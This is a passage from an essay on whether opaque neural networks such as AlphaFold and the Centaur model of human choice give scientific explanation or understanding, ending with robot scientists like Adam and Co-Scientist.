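Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which has two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin can stay where its own kind is in the minority. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city. To learn whether they did, researchers had to study why people move house. Knowing the path of each coin, or the programming language used to run the model, would not have helped.

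Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque, so she attributes the differences in the understanding they provide to the evidence that links each model to the world. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so they can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another predicts many diseases from patients' records, but it seems to rely partly on which tests doctors chose to order, so it gives less insight into why people fall ill. The third predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its developers thought its success supported a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also responded to grooming and the conventions of dating photographs.

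Neural networks that forecast weather do fairly well by this standard. Their inputs include pressure, humidity and temperature, which meteorologists know affect later weather, and thousands of weather stations provide measurements for checking their predictions.

Sullivan points out that a climate scientist can use a program that computes factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, without knowing how it does so. Tim Räz and Beisbart reply that a network is opaque in a different way. The scientist knows what a factorial is, but nobody has a comparable rule for recognising a handwritten 7. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them, so with a network even the function is known only through examples.

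They also argue that evidence about the link depends on knowing what the network does. A program trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The prediction was accurate because doctors had given the asthma patients more intensive care, so using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. Sullivan could call this link uncertainty, but researchers had to find out that the program was relying on asthma before they could know to investigate it.

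Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can suggest possible causes and reveal connections worth studying, but they deny that this amounts to knowing why something actually happened. Sullivan's three cases do not refute them. She varies the evidence while keeping opacity the same, so her comparison shows that evidence matters but cannot show that opacity doesn't. Testing whether opacity matters would require two models with similarly good evidence and different degrees of opacity.

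Weather forecasting comes close to providing such a pair. IFS and AIFS start from the same estimate of the atmosphere, and forecasters test both against the same weather. If both correctly predict that a storm will strengthen, a meteorologist can use IFS to calculate how much of the strengthening came from condensing water vapour and how much from contrasts in temperature. With AIFS, the meteorologist can change the input and see whether the storm still strengthens, but cannot calculate the contribution of each process, because nobody knows which of the model's internal numbers, if any, represent those processes.

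## Protein structure prediction

Physical laws should determine both the weather and the shapes of proteins, but before neural networks, biologists mostly could not calculate those shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a shape that most of the protein's functions depend on.

The "protein folding problem" covers two easily confused questions: what shape a given sequence of amino acids takes, and how and why the chain folds into that shape. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind network that Andrews uses as a case study, largely answered the first question in 2020. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) describes the network as a black box that "casts little light on the process of folding".

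### Why simulation was too slow

Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen used chemicals to unfold an enzyme, ribonuclease. When he removed them, the enzyme returned to its old shape and worked again. He concluded that a protein's sequence determines its structure. According to his thermodynamic hypothesis, the protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on the forces between its atoms and how freely the atoms can move.

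This suggests predicting a structure by calculating the free energy of every possible shape and choosing the shape with the lowest. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, point out that it is hard to find an energy formula that is both accurate and quick to compute, and that there are far too many shapes to search. If each of 100 residues could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes, and a computer that checked ten trillion a second would need more than 10²⁷ years to check them all.

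Real chains fold quickly, so they cannot be going through every possible shape. A program can simulate folding by calculating the forces on every atom, moving the atoms slightly and repeating, but each step covers only about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so a millisecond of folding takes 500 billion steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence*, note that even small proteins require months of computing on graphics processors or specially built machines.

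### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 uses evidence from evolution instead. Given a sequence, it first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines them up, so that matching residues share a column. Here is an invented example with the electric charges at three positions:

| Species | Position 12 | Position 45 | Position 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | + | + | − |
| Chicken | + | − | − |
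| Frog | − | + | + |
| Carp | − | − | + |

Positions 12 and 80 always have opposite charges, while position 45 varies independently. We would expect this pattern if 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that gave them the same charge would push them apart and might damage the protein, unless a second mutation restored the attraction. Four species are too few to rule out coincidence or shared ancestry. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) found in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences and improves little beyond 100.

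The network has two main parts. The first, the Evoformer, works on two tables, one of the related sequences and one with an entry for every pair of residues. It passes information between them through 48 blocks of calculations. Its designers based some of these calculations on triangles of residues, because the distances between any three residues must be consistent with one another. If one residue is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from a second, and the second is 6 ångströms from a third, the first and third can be at most 11 ångströms apart.

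The structure module then converts the tables into a shape. It treats the residues as separate pieces, starts them all at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. The program feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on measured structures from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. As King observes, the network does not derive structures from a compact symbolic theory of folding. After it predicts a structure, a conventional physics-based program can adjust the atoms to remove unrealistic bonds and overlaps, but this does not make the structure more accurate.

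AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances around the residue would match those in an experimental structure. A score above 70 generally means that the chain's backbone is correct at that residue, and a score above 90 that the details are too. For 10,795 chains published after the training data ended, the correlation between average confidence and actual accuracy was 0.76.

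### The 2020 test and the state of prediction in 2026

Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) asks research groups to predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The error measure excludes the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues. On a later set of 3,144 chains without close relatives in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms.

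DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Manyika (2026) reports in *Introductory Notes* that 3.3 million scientists have used them. ESMFold, a language model trained on protein sequences, predicts structures without first aligning the sequences of related proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. On a standard test, it placed small molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method that also had to find the binding site.

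The newest systems are moving beyond predicting single structures. *RumiFold* (2026) trains a general language model to predict how proteins fold and to answer questions about what they do. But accuracy remains uneven. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* finds that AlphaFold 3 does significantly better when its training data contain a similar complex. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that AI models failed to predict important shape changes in the most recent CASP it covers.

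Zhang and colleagues built FoldScape, a network that generates protein shapes for any chosen stage of folding. They trained it on about a million shapes from simulations of 10,000 proteins. Many of these simulations started from structures predicted by AlphaFold, and some used simplified forces that pull residues together if they touch in the final structure. Simulations with these forces can suggest how a protein reaches a known shape, but they cannot explain why it has that shape, because the shape is one of their assumptions.

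### Evidence for a learned energy function

Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function, a score that is best near the true structure, and needs related sequences only to find the right region to search. To test this, they gave the network a protein's sequence without related sequences, together with a candidate structure that might be right or wrong. They scored each candidate by the network's confidence and by how closely the network's output resembled the candidate.

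The test used 133 proteins with thousands of candidate structures each. The average rank correlation between the method's score and the candidates' true accuracy was 0.925, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Rosetta, a program with a hand-designed energy function, reached 0.760. Yet AlphaFold's own predictions were poor when it had neither candidates nor related proteins to work from, so it could recognise good structures that it could not find itself. The method also outperformed every other entry in CASP's 2020 contest for ranking candidates. AlphaFold had not trained on the proteins in that contest, so it could not have memorised their structures.

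This is good evidence that the network contains a general score for how well a sequence fits a shape. It is weaker evidence that the score represents physical forces, because statistics about which residues usually sit near each other might also produce such a score. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely and do not claim that the score is a literal free energy.

Folding pathways offer another kind of test, since the training data contain only finished structures. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, treated the intermediate structures that eight programs produce as predicted pathways and compared them with experiments. According to *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*, the test covered 170 proteins, of which 90 fold in one step and 80 in several. The predicted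 pathways contained some information about folding, but a simple classifier that used features such as chain length did better.

Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, obtained a more favourable result by weakening and slightly blurring the network's weights in more and more of its blocks. The predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, unfolded in the order known from folding experiments, whereas random changes of the same size produced broken chains. The network therefore seems to represent more stable contacts more robustly. However, it may have learned this from evolution, if the contacts that hold a protein together are also the best preserved across related sequences.

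### Changing the binding site

If a model has learned physics, its predictions should change when someone removes the forces responsible for them. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this on AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. They used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Positively charged residues help to hold the negatively charged ATP in place. The researchers replaced the 11 residues whose side chains touch it, in three different ways, and also ran physical simulations of each version:

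| Residues at the binding site | Share of simulated time ATP stayed bound |
|---|---|
| Natural | 0.61 |
| All glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 |
| All phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0.00 |
| Residues of unlike size and polarity | 0.00 |

With the glycine version, all four models kept ATP in its usual position. This is a minor failure at most, because ATP stayed bound for much of the simulation. The other two versions are better tests. With phenylalanine, two models left ATP entirely inside the crowded site, while the other two moved it but were still biased towards the site. With the dissimilar residues, all four models kept ATP in the site, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

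Masters and colleagues then made the same kinds of change in 285 complexes. More than half of the small molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. In another test, they changed the small molecule instead. As they blocked more of the points where glucose forms hydrogen bonds, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket, so the model was at least somewhat sensitive to chemistry.

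Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced up to 70 per cent of the residues in each of 200 protein sequences, choosing substitutions that should be as disruptive as possible. With 40 per cent replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. Nobody measured the actual structures of the altered proteins, so we cannot say how many predictions were wrong, but it would be surprising if so many proteins kept their fold after such disruptive changes.

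These results don't necessarily contradict Roney and Ovchinnikov's, because the two groups tested the network under different conditions. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave it no related sequences. Masters and colleagues point out that changing a few residues probably doesn't change which relatives the database search returns, so much of the input stays the same. Even if AlphaFold has a good score for how well a sequence fits a shape, evidence from the relatives may outweigh it. Consistent with this, Feldman and colleagues found that ESMFold, which does not use related sequences as input, responded much more strongly to the substitutions. A more direct test would repeat Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking with altered binding sites and no relatives.

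Physical calculations can still add to whatever the network has learned about energy. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,766 proteins designed to bind to other proteins. Physics-based scores helped identify which ones actually bound, adding information that the networks' confidence scores lacked.

### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds. One end of RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps turn on genes, changes from alpha helices to beta sheets when RfaH binds to its target. The same sequence is stable in both forms, so a model with an accurate energy function should find both.

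In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) used several versions of AlphaFold to generate more than 280,000 structures for 92 proteins that can switch between two folds. They obtained both folds for only 32 of the proteins, even though both were probably in the training data in most cases. Of seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data, they succeeded with one.

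Proteins outside the training data might simply be harder to predict. To check this, Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold, a network with AlphaFold 2's design that other researchers had retrained without most alternative structures. They tested it on eight fold-switching proteins. CFold's training data included the usual fold of all eight but the alternative fold of only one. CFold predicted all nine of these folds. Of the seven alternative folds missing from its training data, it predicted one accurately and with high confidence, after Schafer and Porter had tried thousands of variations. AlphaFold 2, whose training data probably included the seven, predicts most of them.

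CFold was also trained on fewer structures than AlphaFold 2, so it might have missed general principles that AlphaFold 2 learned. Schafer and Porter reply that the same design performs almost as well when trained on 10,000 structures as on over 100,000, and CFold had more than 50,000. That result is for ordinary proteins, though, and rare folds might need more examples. Schafer and Porter acknowledge that the best test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except these alternative folds.

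Memorisation cannot fully explain AlphaFold's success, because AlphaFold also predicts many single structures that were not in its training data. *AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on 400 proteins published after its training data ended. The paper measured similarity to the true structure on a scale from 0 to 1, where values above 0.5 usually indicate the same overall fold. Predictions averaged 0.94 when the model was given related sequences and 0.54 when it was not. A few related sequences, even very different ones, were enough to keep the predictions stable. The most plausible interpretation of all these tests is that AlphaFold has learned how evolutionary patterns correspond to shapes and, to some extent, which shapes suit which sequences, but has not learned the forces in a form that it applies reliably to altered proteins.

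### Explanation, measurement or premise

Explaining a protein's shape in Hempel's sense requires deducing it from the sequence and the laws that govern the forces between atoms. If Anfinsen's hypothesis is right, such a deduction exists, but AlphaFold does not provide it. Its users can state a different generalisation, that residues which change together in evolution are usually close together in the folded protein. Residues change together because they touch, so deducing the shape from this generalisation means reasoning from effect to cause, like deducing a flagpole's height from its shadow.

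Strevens's deletion procedure gives the same result. The sequence of a related protein in a frog has no effect on how a chain folds in a human cell, so it does not belong in an explanation of the folding, although AlphaFold relies on it. The residues that hold ATP belong in an explanation of why it binds, but when Masters and colleagues replaced them, the predictions often stayed the same.

Kitcher's account is more favourable, because a single procedure yields the shapes of millions of proteins. But Kitcher also requires argument patterns to exclude wrong conclusions, and a procedure that gives nearly the same shape after 40 per cent of a sequence has changed may not exclude enough. The procedure also covers less than the physics would, because the evolutionary patterns it uses apply only to living things and their molecules, while the forces that fold a protein also hold water and salt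 crystals together.

A predicted structure can often replace a measurement. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that researchers searching for molecules that bind to a protein did about as well with AlphaFold 2's structures as with experimental ones. A prediction's confidence score gives a rough estimate of its error. Predictions are least reliable as substitutes when a protein is mutated, because they may miss changes in shape that a measurement would show.

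Biologists can also use a predicted structure as a premise in explaining something else. In *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (2024), Victoria Deneke, Andreas Blaha and colleagues studied how sperm attach to eggs. Biologists knew that sperm need the proteins Izumo1 and Spaca6, but not how these work. The researchers used AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, to look for other proteins that bind to them. It predicted that both fit together with a third sperm protein, Tmem81. The researchers then showed that male zebrafish and mice need Tmem81 to be fertile, and that the three proteins interact. In zebrafish, the three proteins together form the site where Bouncer, a protein on the egg, attaches.

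The explanation of why sperm need these proteins can be written as a short argument:

1. The three sperm proteins join together.
2. Joined together, they form the site to which Bouncer attaches.
3. Sperm must attach to Bouncer to fertilise a zebrafish egg.
4. Therefore sperm whose proteins cannot form this group cannot fertilise the egg.

AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions suggested the first premise and helped support the second by showing how the proteins might fit together. The fertility experiments provided a different kind of evidence, because breeding animals without Tmem81 is an intervention. Buijsman argues in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that intervening is the only sure way to identify causes.

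Most of the explanation comes from the second premise, because it connects the shape of the group to what the sperm can do. That premise would explain just as much if the researchers had found the shape with a microscope. Under Strevens's procedure, the conclusion still follows if we delete the statement that AlphaFold-Multimer predicted the group, but not if we delete the statement that the group forms Bouncer's binding site.

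## A model of human choices in 160 experiments

AlphaFold applies one procedure to millions of proteins, which are all chains of the same few amino acids. Human behaviour is more varied, and psychologists explain it with separate theories. A theory of how people weigh risks when gambling, for example, doesn't explain how they plan, explore or learn. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a single network, Centaur, to predict what people choose in 160 experiments on memory, learning, decision-making and other topics. Centaur is therefore a good test of whether a trained model can unify a field.

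### Training and scores

The data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers transcribed every experiment by hand into ordinary language. For a slot-machine experiment, the text explains the task and then lists each choice the participant made and the resulting reward.

They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the original total. The loss covered only the participants' choices, not the rest of the text.

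The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the others. If a model gives probability p to the choice a person actually made, its score for that choice is −ln p, so lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69. They compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics, each for its own kind of task:

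| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a field left out of training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

An average of 0.44 means that a model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, and 0.56 means 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. In the planning task, people choose spaceships that fly to planets with treasure, and the new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment that were not in its training data.

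The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because each model used one set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit a specialised model to each person separately. Centaur can still pick up a person's habits, since it reads their whole session up to the current choice. The specialised model's score of 0.98 with three slot machines is also easy to beat, since guessing among three options scores 1.10. The researchers had fitted that model to a task with two machines.

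### Using Centaur to correct a simple theory

Centaur is as opaque as other large networks, but Binz and colleagues didn't need to know how it works to use its predictions to find patterns that a simpler theory misses. When a simple theory fails to predict a choice, the person may have chosen at random, or the theory may have missed a pattern. If Centaur predicts the same choice well, the theory missed a pattern. This method, scientific regret minimisation, normally requires a huge data set from the experiment being studied, but Centaur made it possible for an experiment with fewer than 100 participants.

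In that experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had each rated good (1) or bad (0). The experts' reliability ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. The original study considered three strategies: adding up the ratings weighted by reliability, counting the good ratings, and following the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently ("take-the-best").

Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested, among other things, that people count good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted the choices better than the three original strategies, but Centaur fitted them better still. The formula's AIC, a measure of misfit that also penalises adjustable numbers, was 181.7, and Centaur's was 72.5. The researchers then examined the ten choices where Centaur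 had the largest advantage over the formula. In all ten, the person had picked the product that had fewer good ratings but was favoured by a more reliable expert.

They therefore replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of counting and take-the-best. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B:

| Scoring rule | Weights for the four experts | A | B |
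|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average, with 70% take-the-best | 1, 0.65, 0.475, 0.3875 | 1 | 1.125 |

The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(β(B − A))), where A and B are the scores and β measures how consistently the person follows them. With β at 4, DeepSeek-R1's rule gives A a probability of 2 per cent, because there is no tie to break. The average gives A 38 per cent, and if take-the-best has more than 80 per cent of the weight, A becomes the more likely choice. Anyone can read the revised formula, and its AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

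The revised formula improves on the earlier one, but it was scored on the same participants' choices that prompted the revision. It therefore fits well partly because it was revised to match those choices. Binz and colleagues also conclude that people combine two heuristics and do not add up weighted ratings. This doesn't follow because, as the table shows, an average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The formula fits equally well if people add up weighted ratings but give the experts different weights from those the original study assumed.

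### Predicting a choice and acting like a person

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model can predict each next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose someone chooses the left slot machine 50 times, notices that the right one now pays better, and chooses that one 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule made the choices itself, starting with the left machine, it would never switch.

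They had Centaur play such a game, in which the better machine changed after 50 rounds. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Unmodified Llama predicted choices less accurately but switched more like a person would. They compared the models with a simulated learner, not human participants, but never switching would be odd in either.

Their second test used human data. In the "horizon task", people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have more time to use what they learn. Centaur failed to show this difference, although the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people on the same task, 54.1 points compared with 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. The earnings are compatible with Namazova and colleagues' result, since two players can earn the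 same in different ways. The findings on exploration are harder to reconcile. In a third test, Centaur made far more errors than people do on a card-sorting task that was new to it.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested whether Centaur has the limits that every person has. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news story from *Science*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. It could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that nobody had put it through severe tests of the effects that matter most to psychological theory.

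### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Other critics suspected that Centaur predicts people's choices largely from their previous ones. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur outperformed specialised models even when they removed the task description. When they removed the choice history in other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models.

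Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks Centaur predicts best and altered the text in three ways. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions and with the false instruction, and on two when it had only the choices. It always did better with the original text, so it was using some of the information that was removed.

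Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because Centaur predicts what a person does next. If the instructions say "always J" but the person has chosen F half the time, a good predictor should base its prediction on those past choices. A simulated participant should follow the instructions, so the test would be more informative if Centaur made all the choices itself, starting with no record. The results do show that a good score in these tasks is poor evidence that a model represents what the task is about.

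Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether even a perfect match with people's choices would show that a model works as people do. They call inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like behaviour the "ascription fallacy". An aeroplane, for example, flies by a different mechanism from a bird. They also gave a description of how the planning task works to other language models that had no special training on it, and some of these fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

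Binz and colleagues had also offered as evidence that Centaur's internal numbers predicted participants' brain activity better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without Centaur's special training can also match the brain data closely. Together, the two results remove much of the reason to think that this training made Centaur work more like people, though neither shows that it works differently from them.

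### A reply from simulated experiments

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's authors had not answered the site's questions about one critical study by publication. The closest thing to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, by Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026). Three of its authors helped to build Centaur, and Strittmatter also co-wrote Namazova and colleagues' critique.

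They accept that Centaur differs from people in places, but argue that a simulator used to choose between theories only has to be right where the theories disagree. To test this, they had a program search for theories of how people choose between two products, using only Centaur's simulated choices. They then checked the two resulting theories against ten experiments with people.

The better one predicted the share of people choosing each product with a typical error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 for take-the-best and about 40 for counting. Theories that the same program had found using human participants did slightly better, at about 13 points, but they had the advantage of being built from those ten experiments.

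This answers the claim that theories found with Centaur can only be theories of Centaur, but the test was modest. Take-the-best and counting both ignore the size of the differences between products, which could vary in these experiments, so a weighted sum would have been a stronger rival. Jagadish and colleagues also point out that their task was close to Centaur's training data, gave participants no feedback and consisted of independent choices. The failures Namazova and colleagues found in learning from feedback could therefore not arise in this task. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when the experiments move further from the training data or when the competing theories make similar predictions.

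### One model, but how many theories?

Like the imagined network for gases, Centaur unifies its 160 tasks in Friedman's sense only if evidence about one kind of task also supports its predictions about other kinds. Some of the evidence seems to do this, because training Llama on other kinds of task improved its score on logical reasoning.

What carried over might be something general about human thought, a habit such as repeating or alternating answers, or merely the way the transcripts mark a choice. A habit found in many tasks would still be a shared regularity, and stating it once would be a small gain by Friedman's count. But the habit would not explain why people explore more when they have six choices left.

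Kitcher asks whether a few strict patterns of argument yield many conclusions. Centaur applies the same calculation to every transcript. With its weights fixed, that calculation rules out a great deal, but it still allows a participant who remembers 256 digits. The general method is even less strict, since the researchers could have trained the same network to predict creatures with very different minds. Their freedom to choose billions of weights is like that of a chemist who can pick a new formula for every compound.

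The formula for choosing products, by contrast, shows how the ratings combine, but it covers only one kind of choice and doesn't apply to slot machines or memory. If psychologists used Centaur to improve a simple theory for every task in Psych-101, they might end up with one opaque predictor and a long list of readable theories, and still not know how the theories are related. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step.

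### Freeborn on fractured understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that a network can understand something without unifying it well. Freeborn means "understand" in a thin sense that requires neither consciousness nor knowledge of causes, and sets four conditions. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment, so applying the conditions to Centaur extends the account:

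| Condition for understanding a property | Evidence about Centaur |
|---|---|
| The system contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target | It predicts most next choices well, but does badly when it has to play a changing game by itself |
| The model tracks the property without memorising it | It predicts new people, a new story and a third slot machine |
| Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target | The text connects each letter to an option, but Centaur often predicts well without that information |
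| The system can use the model to derive the property | It calculates a probability for each possible next choice |

To check for memorisation, Freeborn proposes changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the prediction stays the same. The magic carpets are a good example of such a change, and Centaur passes the test. But a model whose predictions didn't depend on the task at all would pass too. Freeborn presents the test only as a necessary condition, and Centaur also needs a test in which the experimenter changes something that should matter, such as which machine pays better, and checks that the prediction changes.

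On these conditions, Centaur has some understanding of what a person will choose next, given what that person has already done. The case that it understands how people approach the tasks is much weaker. This fits Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, the view that networks typically learn real regularities but store them as a patchwork of locally reliable rules. Training rewards accurate predictions, so once a patchwork predicts well enough, there is little pressure to replace it with a few general principles.

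Freeborn's clearest example is a network that learns addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it gets the training sums right but fails on others. If training also penalises large weights, the network may later find a rule that works for every pair. Freeborn describes this change using the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's distinction between unified hypotheses, in which evidence for one part supports the others, and "monstrous" ones, which merely join unrelated claims. Before the change, getting one sum right gives little reason to expect the network to get another right, but afterwards the same rule produces both answers.

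Freeborn also reports a dispute over whether explanation requires unification. Prasetya argues that neural networks don't explain in Kitcher's sense, because each needs its own enormous derivation. Erasmus and Brunet reply that something can unify less than Newton's laws do and still be an explanation. Even if they are right, someone would have to say which part of Centaur explains people's choices. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue more generally, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, that researchers must specify which features of a model they attribute to the system it represents. Nobody has yet done this for Centaur in enough detail to explain a particular choice.

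The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because almost any network succeeds at some things and fails at others. Votsis's distinction suggests a stricter test, in which researchers could train copies of Centaur without any of the memory experiments, then test them on memory tasks with the participants' previous choices removed. If training on gambling and planning still improved the predictions by more than learning the answer format would explain, the different parts of Centaur would share something more than people's habit of repeating their earlier choices.

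## Machines that propose and test hypotheses

Binz and colleagues asked a language model how people might be choosing between products, but they decided which of its ideas to test. Other systems carry out more of the research cycle. King uses the term "AI Scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, designs experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. AlphaFold and Centaur don't meet this definition because people gave them the question, the training data and the measure of success.

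### Adam and the missing yeast genes

King considers the robot Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and testing them physically. King's group at Aberystwyth University started it up at the end of 2005 and published its main results in 2009. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains how it worked.

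Adam studied baker's yeast, which makes many of the substances it needs through chains of chemical reactions. Most of these reactions need an enzyme, and each enzyme is encoded by at least one gene. Biologists knew that yeast must have certain enzymes but not which genes encode them. Adam's software included a model of yeast metabolism, written in logic, that connected genes, enzymes and reactions. For an enzyme that helps to make the amino acid lysine, the steps were:

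1. Adam found in the model that the enzyme had no known gene.
2. It looked up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms.
3. It searched the yeast's DNA for similar genes and found several, including one called YER152C. This gave the hypothesis that YER152C encodes the enzyme.
4. From the hypothesis and the model, it deduced that yeast without YER152C should grow differently when given certain compounds.
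5. Its robotic arms and instruments grew yeast with and without the gene, and with and without each compound, and measured how cloudy the liquid became.

Sparkes and colleagues call the third step abduction, inferring a possible fact that would account for known ones. The last two steps are the hypothetico-deductive method. Adam had to test yeast with and without the gene, each with and without the compound, because some compounds help any yeast to grow. If a compound makes normal yeast grow 2 per cent faster and yeast without the gene 15 per cent faster, only the difference of 13 percentage points is evidence about the gene.

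Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. Biologists then verified three of its conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the existing literature. They also found that one was wrong. Adam had concluded that a gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, because yeast without the gene responded as predicted in tests with 11 compounds. But the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, and losing it could have produced the same growth. (Some evidence suggests that the gene does both jobs.)

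Semmelweis made a similar mistake when he thought that only matter from corpses caused childbed fever. He could correct it when new cases appeared, but Adam could not have formulated the rival hypothesis, however many experiments it ran, because its model did not represent this kind of regulation.

Adam also chose its experiments. In work on another group of yeast genes, it selected them to minimise the total cost of identifying all the genes, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*. Suppose that one of eight genes encodes an enzyme, and each is equally likely to be the one. An experiment that divides the genes into two groups of four always leaves four candidates. An experiment on a single gene leaves one candidate one time in eight and seven otherwise, an average of 6.25. The first experiment is more informative, but the second may be the better choice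 if it costs far less.

People did much of the work beforehand. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped build the model of metabolism and designed the basic experimental format, including the growth conditions. After that, people mainly had to supply Adam with yeast and materials.

### Co-Scientist and a leukaemia compound

Adam could only propose that some gene encodes some enzyme. Systems based on language models can state almost any hypothesis in words, so they have far more hypotheses to choose from and need a way to rank them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system, which divides the work among several agents built on the language model Gemini. A scientist sets a research goal. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, another criticises them, and another runs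 a tournament that compares them in pairs through simulated debates. The winners gain points, as in the Elo system for rating chess players. A further agent rewrites promising hypotheses, which re-enter the tournament.

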